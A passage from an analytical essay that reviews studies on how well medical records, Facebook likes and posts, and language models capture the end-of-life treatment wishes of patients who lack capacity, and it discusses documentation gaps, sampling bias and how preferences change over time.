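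The Norwegian study *Revealing the Missing Person Within the Data* (Cassidy, Lintvedt and colleagues, 2026) used the files of 14 patients with both mental and physical illnesses to follow them through many services. Of 1,116 contacts with services, 121 (10.8%) included non-clinical information from the patient, such as life events, people who gave support, or the aim of staying independent at home. An earlier paper by the same team, *Moving forward, leaving the patients behind?* (2026), reports 121 of 1,117 records as 9%, which appears to be a slip, because either total gives about 11%.

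The share across the complete files is probably below 11%, because the researchers had already excluded documents containing only clinical descriptions or medication lists. But the sample is very small and unusual. The files run from 1956 to 2024, and ten of the 14 patients had died, leaving records from before 2007. The earlier paper also describes a patient with cancer, anxiety and depression who asked for help getting to a local café with a mobility aid, to be among people again, but the services sent a nurse to the patient's home.

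Hospital records often omit where a patient wants to die, though this is among the simplest wishes to write down. *Measurement and documentation of quality indicators for the end-of-life care*, a national review of Dutch hospital records, found the preferred place of death recorded for 30.5% of patients admitted for palliative or terminal care and 17.7% of those admitted for other reasons. *Implementation of a complex intervention to improve care for patients* describes two hospital sites where a programme encouraged staff to discuss the subject, but only 30% and 44% of patients' notes included it.

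Some of these wishes may be recorded in another organization's files. A general practitioner or nursing home may have discussed them with the patient, and the Dutch researchers point out that hospital staff often can't see those records. Norway had 41 record systems from 29 vendors, according to a government count that Cassidy and colleagues cite. If the law allowed the files to be joined, an algorithm with access to all of them would find more than any one hospital does.

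### Missing instructions in emergency departments

Emergency staff have the least time to look for a patient's wishes, and they normally attempt resuscitation if they find none. In *Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status*, Eygnor, Allen and colleagues (2025) checked 9,321 visits to nine Pennsylvania emergency departments by patients whom a computer model flagged as at high risk of dying within a year, or who went to intensive care. The records had no living will for 94.6% of the visits, no healthcare power of attorney for 93.0%, and no portable order about life-sustaining treatment for 95.8%.

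Their first automated count was wrong because it treated a living will as present if a staff member had ticked a box to show that they had asked about one. The researchers caught the mistake by checking samples by hand. A model trained on those boxes would have mistaken a record that staff had asked about a living will for the patient's own instructions.

*Code Status Documentation Availability and Accuracy Among Emergency Patients with End-stage Disease* (Russell, Hall and colleagues, 2021) reports a timed search for the code status of 85 patients seen in Kingston, Ontario, in the summer of 2016. A researcher spent up to 15 minutes per patient checking accompanying papers and the electronic record, and found no code status for 54 of them (63%). He also interviewed 32 of the patients or their surrogates. Twenty said that they, or the patient they spoke for, would not want resuscitation, but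 ten of those had no document to support it. Fourteen of the 32 hadn't known that staff would attempt resuscitation unless a document ruled it out or a surrogate declined it. Twelve reported having an advance directive, but only one had brought it.

Patients often have no document recording their wishes. *Are older and seriously ill inpatients planning ahead for future medical care?* reports interviews with 186 patients in an Australian hospital, of whom 27% had recorded their wishes in a directive or care plan. Such documents can be far more common in nursing homes. *Prevalence, content and significance of advance care planning in nursing home patients* found at least one care plan for 97% of 367 nursing home patients who had died. However, most patients' last plan was written in their final month of life, so a model trained on these files would learn mainly about people already close to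 death.

### What "full code" means

A code status of "full code" can mean that a patient understood resuscitation and asked for it, that she said yes to a hurried question, or that nobody asked and the default stood. In practice, staff also treat an empty field as "full code". Code status is appealing as training data because it is a structured field with a few possible values and hospitals often fill it in, but a model trained to predict it would learn a mix of what patients want and which patients the staff never asked.

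A do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order is ambiguous too, because it looks the same in the chart whether the patient insisted on it or never heard of it. Doody, Davidson and Lombard (2024), in *Do not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation decision-making process*, reviewed 58 studies of these orders. In one study, the medical team had made 66% of the decisions without asking the patient or anyone close to the patient. Such an order may be good medicine, for instance when resuscitation could not work, but it is evidence of a doctor's judgment rather than the patient's values.

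The way doctors ask also affects the answer. *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions*, a Swiss study by Becker, Gross and colleagues, tested an approach in which doctors discussed the likely outcomes of resuscitation. With this approach, more patients preferred a do-not-resuscitate order, and patients felt less uncertain about their decision. Since the trial assigned the approach at random, differences in patients' values are unlikely to explain the result. Two hospitals serving similar people could therefore have quite different code status records because one explains resuscitation better, and an algorithm might mistake this for a difference in their patients' values.

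### When the chart and the patient disagree

The largest comparison of patients' wishes with their medical orders in these audits comes from a Canadian study, *Failure to Engage Hospitalized Elderly Patients and Their Families* (Heyland, Barwich and colleagues, 2013). Researchers interviewed 278 patients at 12 hospitals in 2011 and 2012. They were 80 years old on average and at high risk of dying within six months. A researcher asked each patient what kind of care they would want if they got worse, then checked the chart straight after the interview, so patients had little time to change their minds.

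The researchers had both a stated preference and a written order for 199 patients, and the two matched in 30.2% of cases. The largest gap was in comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms without prolonging life. Fifty-six patients (28.1%) wanted comfort care alone, but only nine (4.5%) had an order for it. Another 77 patients had expressed a preference but had no order. Only 12 of them wanted aggressive treatment including resuscitation, which is roughly what all 77 would have received by default.

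Other studies found much better agreement. In a review of 58 studies, Doody and colleagues report that patients' preferences disagreed with the code status in their charts 23.7% of the time, and that the chart was wrong for 40% of patients who had an advance directive. Both figures come from a single hospital survey in Basel (Becker, Kuenzli and colleagues, 2020, *Code status discussions in medical inpatients*). In Kingston, the documents Russell and colleagues found mostly matched what patients or surrogates said in the interviews.

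The studies measured different things. Heyland and colleagues distinguished several levels of care, including mixtures of comfort and full medical care, so a chart could be wrong in more ways than if it recorded only whether to resuscitate. A yes-or-no field also matches the wishes of any patient who wants resuscitation, even if nobody has spoken to her, because resuscitation is the default. The Kingston documents were often forms completed specifically to state the patient's wishes. A dedicated form therefore deserves more trust than a routine hospital order, and a developer who pools the two would lose that distinction. An entry that was correct when written can also become outdated.

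### From conversation to note

Clinicians decide which of a patient's remarks enter the record. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) video-recorded 49 visits to US veterans' clinics and compared the transcripts with the notes. Psychosocial matters appeared in the notes 92% of the time when the clinician raised them and 45% of the time when the patient did. For medical matters, the figures were 49% and 31%, respectively.

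This pattern makes patients' values harder to find in notes. A patient who dreads ending up in a nursing home like her brother will often mention it unprompted, and the recordings suggest that such remarks are the most likely to be left out. With only 11 clinicians, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 92% and 45% is wide.

Nearly half of the notes also referred to information or observations that the reviewers couldn't verify in the transcript of the conversation. Some of it may have been true, since a doctor can notice a limp without mentioning it. Weiner and colleagues suspect that templates caused many of the discrepancies. A template inserts ready-made text, such as normal findings from a physical examination, and the clinician is supposed to correct whatever doesn't apply.

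Suresh and colleagues also note that clinicians copy a lot of text from earlier notes. If a doctor writes in March that a patient "wants everything done" and colleagues paste the sentence into 30 later notes, the record contains 31 statements of one wish. If the patient tells a nurse in October that she has had enough, that appears only once. A program that goes by frequency, as a fine-tuned P4 tends to, would favor the March statement.

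Patients who read their own health records often report mistakes in them. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* covers 6,157 people in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden, of whom 47.9% reported errors and 35.5% reported omissions. Some of the errors might be wrong dates rather than wrong accounts of what patients want, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But if patients could check, while still well, what a model had taken from their notes, they would probably find plenty to correct.

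### Whose wishes go unrecorded

If clinicians recorded the wishes of a random fifth of patients, a model could still learn from that fifth what the others want. This inference is less reliable when patients' wishes affect how likely those wishes are to be recorded. Statisticians call such data missing not at random.

As an invented example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients want comfort care and 700 want treatment to prolong life. Clinicians record the wishes of 40% of the first group and 10% of the second.

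| | Want comfort care | Want life-prolonging treatment | Share wanting comfort care |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Wish on record | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| No wish on record | 180 | 630 | 22% |

A model trained on the recorded wishes would learn that 63% of patients want comfort care, about twice the true share. The error is larger for patients with no recorded wish, only 22% of whom want comfort care, and these are the patients for whom families and doctors would consult the model. Its advice would favor withholding treatment from this group, most of whom want it. Collecting more records would make the 63% estimate more precise but would not correct the bias. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem either, because it would compare the model's predictions with recorded wishes, which have the same bias.

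A plausible reason for such a difference is that a patient who wants every treatment usually gets it without signing anything, whereas one who refuses resuscitation needs an order. The Kingston interviews are consistent with this explanation. Ten of the 20 people who wanted no resuscitation had a document to support it, compared with three of the 12 who wanted resuscitation. Among the 13 patients with such documents, 77% refused resuscitation, compared with 63% of all 32 patients. The numbers are small, and Russell and colleagues counted unsure patients as wanting resuscitation. This may explain part of the gap, since undecided people have little reason to complete a form.

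At the hospitals that Heyland and colleagues studied, the orders had the opposite bias and greatly understated the wish for comfort care. A developer therefore can't measure the bias at one hospital and apply the same correction everywhere.

A study from Iowa shows how hard it is to separate patients' wishes from recording habits. Ji, Albashayreh and Gilbertson-White (2025), in *Disparities in Advance Care Planning*, used software to search 3.6 million notes about 14,729 older adults with heart failure, cancer or dementia. The software sorted what it found into four groups: comfort only, life-sustaining treatment only, a mixture, or no preference. The odds of having a comfort preference on record were 50% higher for patients with heart failure and 56% higher for patients with dementia. (Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't.) Cancer patients had 12%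 higher odds of having a preference for life-sustaining treatment on record.

People with dementia may want comfort care more often, their doctors may raise the subject more often, or their doctors may raise it with relatives who want comfort care for them. The notes would look the same in each case. The older the patients were, the less likely their notes were to contain a wish for life-sustaining treatment, which could also reflect either what the patients wanted or what their doctors thought worth offering.

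Whether women or men are better documented depends on the type of information. Women in the Iowa study had 11% higher odds than men of having any care priority on record, and Eygnor and colleagues found advance directives for 29.1% of women's visits and 25.5% of men's. But at Johns Hopkins, doctors wrote personal details about 70% of the men and 60% of the women.

Developers can try to correct for missing data by comparing patients of the same age, sex and diagnosis. This works only if patients with a recorded wish want the same things as similar patients without one. Developers can't check this from the records alone. Someone has to ask a sample of the patients who have no recorded wish, so the project still depends on elicitation.

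Even audits that ask patients about their values leave some people out. Heyland and colleagues screened 1,231 patients and excluded 292 for cognitive impairment and 179 because they spoke neither English nor French. Doctors would most want predictions for patients who already lack capacity, but almost nobody can check whether those patients' charts are right.

### What software can extract

Reading 3.6 million notes by hand would take years, so Ji and colleagues used Priorities-BERT, an older type of language model that sorts text into categories. They report an accuracy of 90.91%, but how good that is depends on how many notes contain preferences. If only 5% did, a program that labeled every note "none" would be 95% accurate without finding a single preference. Errors can also accumulate across a patient's record. The Iowa patients had an average of 244 notes each, so if the program misclassified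 9% of notes, it would get about 22 wrong per patient.

Besides sorting, newer language models can find a remark in a long discharge summary and quote it with its date, much like the retriever Marchegiani proposed for messages. They can also identify whether the patient or her daughter said it, and flag that 30 notes repeat one pasted sentence, which would undo some of the harm of copying. These abilities improve on keyword search and would make an old conversation easier to find in an emergency.

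But a model can extract only what someone wrote. Most of the patients whom Heyland and colleagues interviewed had thought about care at the end of life (76.3%), and most of those had discussed their wishes with someone, usually a relative. Of the patients who had discussed their wishes, only 30.3% had talked to their family doctor, and 55.3% to any member of a healthcare team. On admission, staff had asked just 24.8% of patients about earlier discussions or documents. Relatives therefore often knew wishes that were missing from the chart. A model that read charts better still could not find those wishes, and if it produced an answer anyway, it would be guessing from other patients.

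Software that records consultations could reduce how much of the conversation is left out of the notes. Weiner and colleagues suggest using it to pick up concerns that clinicians miss, and Suresh and colleagues think AI could add personal information to notes without giving doctors more work. A full transcript would preserve the remark about the brother in the nursing home, but it would not help if nobody talked about values, as the Canadian caregiver reported.

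Prompting clinicians to ask about patients' values works better, at least when they respond to the prompt. *Characterizing the Documentation of Time-Limited Trials in Goals of Care Notes* (Piscitello, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) examines a standard note used at 21 American hospitals, which has a section for the patient's values. Clinicians filled in that section in 90% of 5,475 notes. However, the notes came from 47,699 admissions of seriously ill patients, so about 11% of admissions had one. (The article also cites much higher earlier figures for the hospital system, from 28% to over 70% depending on the patient's risk of dying, and doesn't explain the difference.) Only relatives or friends were present in 40% of the conversations, so some of the "patient values" in these notes are a surrogate's account.

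*Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults* (Ouchi, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of whether a single conversation would lead to more documentation of patients' values later. The trial enrolled 141 patients at three Boston emergency departments who had serious illnesses and no recent record of their goals. Nurses talked by video for about 15 minutes with half of the patients or their caregivers. They asked what mattered to the patient if the illness got worse, and encouraged further discussion with the patient's regular doctor. Six months later, clinicians outside the study had documented the values and preferences of 31.4% of this group, compared with 12.7% of those who received usual care.

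The trial's main outcome did not improve. After a month, patients in the two groups said they were about equally ready to talk to their doctors about the care they would want. The nurses' messages to those doctors, along with anything the patients did, might have contributed to the increase in documentation. 48 of the 70 patients in the conversation group still had nothing about their values in their own clinicians' notes. The nurses had written what patients told them in the record, but the researchers did not count those notes.

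## What studies of social media show about the people who post

People write their own posts, so a wish that a doctor left out of the notes might still appear on Facebook. Lamanna and Byrne relied on this when they proposed adding social media to their autonomy algorithm. Since the early 2010s researchers have measured how much likes and posts reveal about a person, but they have mostly tried to predict personality, politics and illness, which is a step short of predicting what a patient would want from a doctor.

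### Personality from Facebook likes

The research behind Lamanna and Byrne's proposal used myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave its users psychological tests. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) analyzed data from 58,466 American volunteers who shared their likes, profiles and test results. A like is a click that shows approval of a page, such as one for a band, a shop or a slogan. The researchers condensed each volunteer's likes into as many as 100 numbers that reflect which pages people tend to like together. They fitted a formula to predict each attribute, such as age or religion, from these numbers, and tested it on volunteers whose data they had not used to fit it.

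Likes predicted group membership well. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. The rate was 82% for a Christian and a Muslim, and 88% for a gay man and a straight man. Personality was harder to predict. Most of this research uses the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. Predicted and measured scores correlated at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the other three traits. The correlation for satisfaction with life was 0.17.

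The percentages measure how often a model can tell two people apart when one comes from each group, not how accurately it can classify one patient. A model that gets 88% of such pairs right might recognize 80% of gay men and mislabel 20% of straight men. The researchers classed 4.3% of the men in their sample as gay. Among 1,000 men with that proportion, the model would correctly label 34 of the 43 gay men but would also label 191 straight men as gay, so about 85% of the men it labeled gay would be straight. A model that predicts an uncommon treatment preference would have the same problem.

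Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer's predictions from Facebook likes correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, and ratings by their Facebook friends correlated at 0.49. Part of the improvement over the 2013 study may come from the questionnaire, because the earlier one had only 20 items and longer questionnaires give steadier scores. According to the University of Cambridge, the computer needed 10 likes to judge personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse.

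Lamanna and Byrne cite the finding that a model using likes judged personality more accurately than spouses did, which seems important because spouses so often act as surrogates. But the median volunteer in 2013 had 68 likes, too few by these figures for the model to beat even a friend. The comparison was also about personality, and a wife who underrates her husband's extraversion may still remember what he said after visiting his father in intensive care.

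### Posts linked to medical records

In *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, Merchant, Asch and colleagues (2019) tested whether patients' Facebook posts predicted 21 groups of diagnoses. They linked about 20 million words of posts by 999 consenting patients of an urban American health system to the patients' health records. Adding the posts to a patient's age, sex and race improved the prediction for 18 of the 21 groups. The posts alone predicted ten groups better than age, sex and race did.

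Given the posts of one patient with a condition and one without, the model could tell which was which in 74% of pairs for diabetes, 64% for depression and 58% for psychoses, where guessing would give 50%. Patients in the top quarter for using words such as "god", "family" and "pray" were 15 times as likely to have a diabetes diagnosis as those in the bottom quarter. With only 49 diabetic patients, the true ratio could be as low as three, and Merchant and colleagues caution that the link may be specific to their patients. Someone looking for values would read "pray" as a sign of faith, but in this hospital it was also associated with diabetes. A model trained there to predict treatment preferences could pick up similar associations that may not hold elsewhere.

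Illness also changes what people write. *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits* reports that patients' Facebook language became more anxious and depressed in the month before they went to an emergency department or entered hospital. *Real-world data and the patient perspective* describes work in which Facebook language predicted a diagnosis of depression up to six months before it appeared in the record. This is promising for screening but a problem for predicting preferences. A patient's last posts before losing capacity are the most recent evidence of her wishes, but she may have written them in unusual distress. If she wrote then that she couldn't go on, a model might treat a symptom as a settled wish. The danger is greatest in psychiatry, where incapacity is most common.

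None of these studies predicted which treatment a patient wanted, and no published study seems to have done so from a person's posts. This may be partly because such predictions are harder to check. Merchant and colleagues could compare their predictions with diagnoses in the record, but recorded treatment wishes are often missing or wrong, so researchers would have to ask the patients. They could give a consenting group like Merchant's scenarios like those Rid and Wendler designed, and test whether posts predict the answers better than age, sex and religion do.

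### What language models infer from posts

Researchers in the early studies needed thousands of people with known test scores to train their models, but a language model can estimate someone's personality from their posts without that training. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Peters and Matz, who asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to do this with Facebook posts. The estimates correlated with people's own scores at 0.29 to 0.33, which is close to the results of the older methods. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues that found correlations between digital footprints and the five traits ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

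A family would also need to know when to trust an estimate. Piastra and Catellani had ChatGPT-4 infer personality from written text and state how confident it was. The correlations were again modest, at about 0.25 to 0.40, and the stated confidence had little to do with accuracy. A predictor with this fault would report similar confidence whether or not its estimate of a patient was accurate.

Earp and colleagues hoped that the P4 would be a "digital psychological twin" of the patient. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested a modest version of this idea. They gave four language models a myPersonality user's posts and asked them to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that user would. They also included two comparisons that much of the earlier work had left out. In one, the model answered without seeing any posts. In the other,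 the answers came from the distribution of scores in the general population.

The posts did not consistently help. The models did best with people near the average. For people with very high or very low scores, their predictions often stayed close to the middle, or were good at one extreme and bad at the other. Giving the models more of a user's text did not reliably reduce the error. When Di Cursi and colleagues instead gave the models the person's actual trait scores, GPT-4 could produce answers that fit them, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. So for at least those traits, GPT-4's difficulty lay in recognizing them from the posts. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, two of the four models, date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may do better. They should still be compared with a model given no posts, because otherwise a prediction that suits most people can be mistaken for insight into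 one person. Such a prediction fails patients with unusual wishes.

The available data also limit this research. According to *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), most evaluations had relied on synthetic text or on labels from crowd workers, who guess a writer's personality instead of measuring it. Some large collections contain real posts. PANDORA, for example, holds about 17 million Reddit comments, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). But its labels give the writers' personality types, so a model trained on them does not learn how those writers feel about ventilators or feeding tubes.

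Other researchers look for values directly, mostly using a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His original list has ten values: security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power. Some of these are relevant to treatment choices. A wish for independence resembles self-direction, and religious faith often goes with tradition. But none covers the choice between living longer and living more comfortably, and two people who rank self-direction first could still disagree about dialysis.

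Readers often disagree about which of these values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts for 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's scheme. Everyone who rated a post about how not all disabilities are visible thought it strongly expressed concern for others, and no one saw tradition in it, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Across 5,211 posts, agreement between raters was low, and an off-the-shelf GPT model agreed with them even less.

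Epstein and colleagues then trained a model to adjust to each reader, using a few of that reader's ratings. People agreed with the model's ratings considerably more than with other people's. The model could learn a reader's habits from a few examples, so the disagreements can't have been mere carelessness. A brother and sister who read their mother's old posts may therefore reach different conclusions because of lasting differences between them. Marchegiani's proposed retriever, which shows relatives the patient's own words, would not remove this difficulty. The ratings also concern only what a post conveys to a reader, and the raters had no means of checking whether the writer holds the value.

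Value extraction is more reliable for groups than for individuals. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) uses it to describe online communities, and presents it as a way to complement surveys of individuals, not replace them. If a program misreads a third of a forum's posts in random ways, the errors partly cancel out over thousands of members, but they may not cancel at all for one patient with three relevant posts.

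### From likes to personality to end-of-life wishes

Lamanna and Byrne argue from likes to personality, and from personality to end-of-life preferences. The first step has good evidence behind it, with correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.56. For the second, they cite *Associations between personality and end-of-life care preferences among men with prostate cancer* (Lattie, Asvat and colleagues, 2016), a survey of 212 men with an average age of 62. Of these men, 67% wanted palliative care and no life support, 17% would accept both, and 16% wanted neither. The men who wanted neither were higher in neuroticism than those who wanted only palliative care, who were the most agreeable of the three groups.

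These differences between group averages show that personality and preferences are related, but the study's summary gives no correlation and doesn't report how many of the men's choices could be predicted from personality. Guessing "palliative care, no life support" for every man would already be right for 67% of them.

The later paper *Neuroticism Is Associated with Preferences for Aggressive End-of-Life Cancer Care* (Alonzi, Perry and Hoerger, 2020) seems to contradict Lattie's result. Among adults with cancer, it found the highest neuroticism in those who wanted only aggressive treatment. The two results may be compatible, because in both studies the more neurotic group did not want palliative care. But that group also refused life support in Lattie's study, whereas it wanted aggressive care in the later one. A patient's neuroticism would therefore be of little help to her family in deciding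 whether to stop the ventilator.

Personality is also a weak guide to whether people plan for dying. In *Personality traits and end-of-life planning in older adults*, Ryser, Vilpert and Maurer (2026) analyzed a survey of 1,524 Swiss adults aged 55 and over. People who were more open to experience thought and talked about the end of life more often, but overall the five traits contributed little. Personality may be more useful for predicting how people like to make medical decisions, which is one of the things Earp and colleagues want the P4 to predict. In *Personality and health care decision-making style* (2007), a study of 5,830 older Americans, those who were more conscientious and more open preferred a more active part in the decision, though that preference doesn't show which treatment they would choose.

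Predicting personality from likes, and then treatment wishes from personality, gives a weak signal even with the best result for likes, a correlation of 0.56. Likes capture only part of a personality, and some traits have no bearing on whether a person wants life support. If personality correlates at 0.3 with wanting life support, as in the earlier invented example, and is the only connection between likes and that wish, the combined correlation is 0.56 × 0.3 = 0.17.

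A correlation of 0.17 would hardly ever change a prediction. In a group like Lattie's, the best guess about a man, with no other information, is that he wants palliative care and no life support, and it has a 67% chance of being right. If the signal from likes and the strength of the preference both follow a bell curve, a man's likes would bring that chance below 50% in only about one case in 200. Even then, the new guess would be right only slightly more than half the time.

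Personality may not be the only connection between likes and treatment preferences. Likes also predict religion and politics, which could affect a person's wishes about dying whatever their temperament. Such connections could make the combined correlation higher than 0.17, or lower if they worked in the opposite direction. Mathematically, correlations of 0.56 and 0.3 allow a third anywhere between −0.62 and 0.96. Lamanna and Byrne write that it "follows" from the two steps that social media could sharpen medical predictions. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but only a study that measures likes and treatment preferences in the same people can test it.

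### What one telling "like" is worth

Lamanna and Byrne's example of a "like" for the Death with Dignity National Center does not require inferring values from personality, but few people would leave such a direct clue. In an invented example, 40% of patients want comfort care, and 1% of them have liked the page, compared with 0.25% of the patients who want treatment to prolong life. Among 100,000 patients, these percentages give the following numbers.

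| | Want comfort care | Want life-prolonging treatment | Share wanting comfort care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked the page | 400 | 150 | 73% |
| Did not like it | 39,600 | 59,850 | 39.8% |
| All patients | 40,000 | 60,000 | 40% |

Liking the page raises the probability that a patient wants comfort care from 40% to 73%, a figure that already allows for people who clicked to please a friend. But only 550 patients liked it, and for the other 99,450 the probability hardly changes. Without this clue, the best strategy is to predict life-prolonging treatment for everyone, which is right for 60,000 patients. With it, the algorithm predicts comfort care for the 550 and is right about 400 of them instead of 150, which raises its overall accuracy from 60% to 60.25%.

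An algorithm could also look for other clues, but even 20 equally informative likes, each from different patients, would add only five percentage points. They would also be hard to discover, because a study the size of Merchant's, with 999 patients, would include only five or six people who had liked the page. That is far too few to establish that the like is four times as common among patients who want comfort care.

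Real data suggest that likes that directly reveal a trait are indeed rare. Fewer than 5% of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as one supporting gay marriage. The model relied on popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, that gay users were only slightly more likely to like. It worked because sexual orientation correlates with many differences in taste. A preference about resuscitation may correlate with far fewer differences in taste in music and television.

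The benefit also depends on what most patients want. *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69% of 5,373 older Americans said they would reject all life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain. If 69% replaces the invented 40%, the like raises the probability of wanting comfort care to 90%. But the algorithm would already have predicted comfort care for every patient, so the like does not make its predictions more accurate. The like could still reassure a daughter who was leaning towards comfort care. To correct the default, the algorithm would need clues that identify the minority who want treatment, and it seems unlikely that there is a popular page for people who want to stay on a ventilator.

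### Posting for an audience

People write even their clear statements online for an audience. In the 1950s the sociologist Erving Goffman compared everyday life to the theater. People act differently in front of different audiences, as a waiter does in the dining room and in the kitchen, and they try to control the impression each audience forms. Psychologists call this impression management. People can mislead others this way without lying, by choosing which true things to show.

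A woman's social media post may reach her children, her employer, her congregation and people she last saw at school all at once. She cannot show each of them a different side, so she may share only what is safe for all of them to see, posting about a holiday but not her catheter. If she has cancer, she may write that she will beat it because her son will read the post, and tell a nurse the same evening that she is tired of treatment. A model trained on her posts would have only the first statement in its data.

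This seems to distort the picture of people's personalities fairly little. In 2010, psychologists studied the profiles of 236 social network users in the United States and Germany. They measured the users' actual personalities with questionnaires, which in the American sample also went to four friends of each user, and asked all the users to describe their ideal selves. Strangers then rated the users' personalities from their profiles. The strangers' average ratings correlated with actual personality at 0.41 for openness and 0.39 for extraversion. Once the psychologists had taken actual personality into account, the users' ideal selves did not predict the ratings.

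However, *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites research in which more active users of social networks came across as more open, conscientious and extraverted online than offline. One explanation is that some shy people use the internet to make up for what they find difficult in person. Profiles could still correlate with personality, since they may rank people correctly from least to most outgoing while making many of them seem more outgoing than they are. But a treatment decision can depend on the absolute level, for instance on whether a patient dreads dependence enough to refuse a treatment that might save her.

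The reassuring result may also not carry over from personality to wishes about illness and death. The users in the 2010 study were 17 to 22 years old, and few people of that age have much reason to post about either. If a recluse presents himself as outgoing, his friends will notice and may comment. They can't check a claim about whether he would accept a tracheostomy, because he may not know himself. Extraversion shows in hundreds of photographs, invitations and jokes, so a stranger can form a fair impression even if some of them are staged, but a view on life support might appear in one post or in none. The strangers judged neuroticism least accurately, with a correlation of only 0.13, and it is the trait that both cancer studies connected with end-of-life preferences.

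Several commentators on the P4 have made similar objections. Funer and Hempeler report that Riddle warns that social pressure may shape the opinions people express online, while Berger and Rahimzadeh warn that the "digital self" may differ from the authentic one. Riddle's objection is easier to apply, and it fits Marchegiani's Alice, who hid her doubts about her church from her family. A user's likes also partly reflect what the platform showed her, because its software decides which pages and posts she sees.

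The appeal to an authentic self is harder to defend. On Goffman's account, people manage impressions everywhere, including in a doctor's office, where a patient may hide her fear or agree to surgery to avoid seeming ungrateful. Families and churches influence advance directives too. The difference between instructing doctors and talking to friends is more useful, because someone who posts about a celebrity's death has no reason to word the post as if a doctor might one day act on it.

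Data that people don't compose for others avoid part of this problem. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* describes "behavioural residue", traces such as browsing histories that people leave without meaning to express anything. These traces are harder to stage than a profile, but they are also harder to interpret because they lack the person's own account of what she means, which a post provides. A woman who searches for hospices may be thinking of herself, her mother or a novel she is writing.

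### Who is missing online

A predictor needs data about the patients it is meant for, but this research has mostly studied young people. The volunteers in Kosinski's study were 25.6 years old on average. In Merchant's study, 70% of the patients were 30 or younger and none was over 65. The seriously ill Canadians whose charts Heyland and colleagues checked, however, were 80 on average. Lamanna and Byrne introduce their algorithm as a response to incapacity among elderly and psychiatric inpatients.

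These samples do not measure how much older people post, because the researchers recruited through a Facebook app and a city hospital. They also do not show whether the correlations hold in old age. A page associated with openness among students may indicate something else, or nothing, among older people. Recruiting older users can also be difficult. Epstein and colleagues wanted the participants who shared their X feeds to match the American population, but they were 17 short of the 109 people aged 55 and over they needed.

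Researchers also exclude people who write little. Of the 1,143 patients who shared their posts and records with Merchant and colleagues, 13% had too few posts to analyze, although most were young and all had volunteered. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Using Social Media Data* leaves out anyone with fewer than 200 words on Facebook and warns that its results may not apply to people who post less or refuse to share. The published accuracy figures therefore apply only to patients with enough text. A hospital that used such a predictor for everyone would also have to count the patients with too little text for a prediction.

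Even those who passed the threshold had not written much. The patients in Merchant's study averaged about 20,000 words each over five years, or about 11 words a day. These studies did not use private messages or emails, which would add far more text and in which people may be franker.

Many people who post often will never have written about the end of life. SHARE-ERIC's *End-of-life planning is not strongly shaped by personality* reports that 42% of the older adults in the Swiss survey avoided thinking about death, and 63% had rarely or never thought about what they wanted for their last months. Only 21% had a living will. A predictor might be useful for the other 79%, but many of them probably had no end-of-life wishes to post about. Those who do write about dying are unlikely to be typical, since Ryser and colleagues found that people who were more open to experience discussed it more.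 As with health records, the data are missing for reasons related to the wishes the model is meant to predict.

Social media covers younger patients better than older ones. A 30-year-old who is unconscious after a crash may have posts and messages going back half her life, and she is less likely than an old man with heart failure to have signed a directive. She has also had less reason to consider what she would want. Coverage of older patients will improve as today's users age. The average volunteer in Kosinski's study is now about 40 and could reach 80 with a digital footprint of more than 50 years, although the likes that the researchers analyzed would date from her twenties.

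## How treatment preferences change over time

An old post or clinic note helps a family only if the patient would still want the same thing. Researchers have tested this by asking the same people the same questions about treatment more than once. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with enough data to calculate the share of answers that stayed the same. That share was above 70% in 17 of them.

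Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reached a much less reassuring conclusion. They reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients, and in ten of these at least half the patients changed a goal or preference. Part of the difference comes from how they counted changes. They included anyone who ever gave a different answer, even if that person later changed back, and used the highest estimate when a study offered several.

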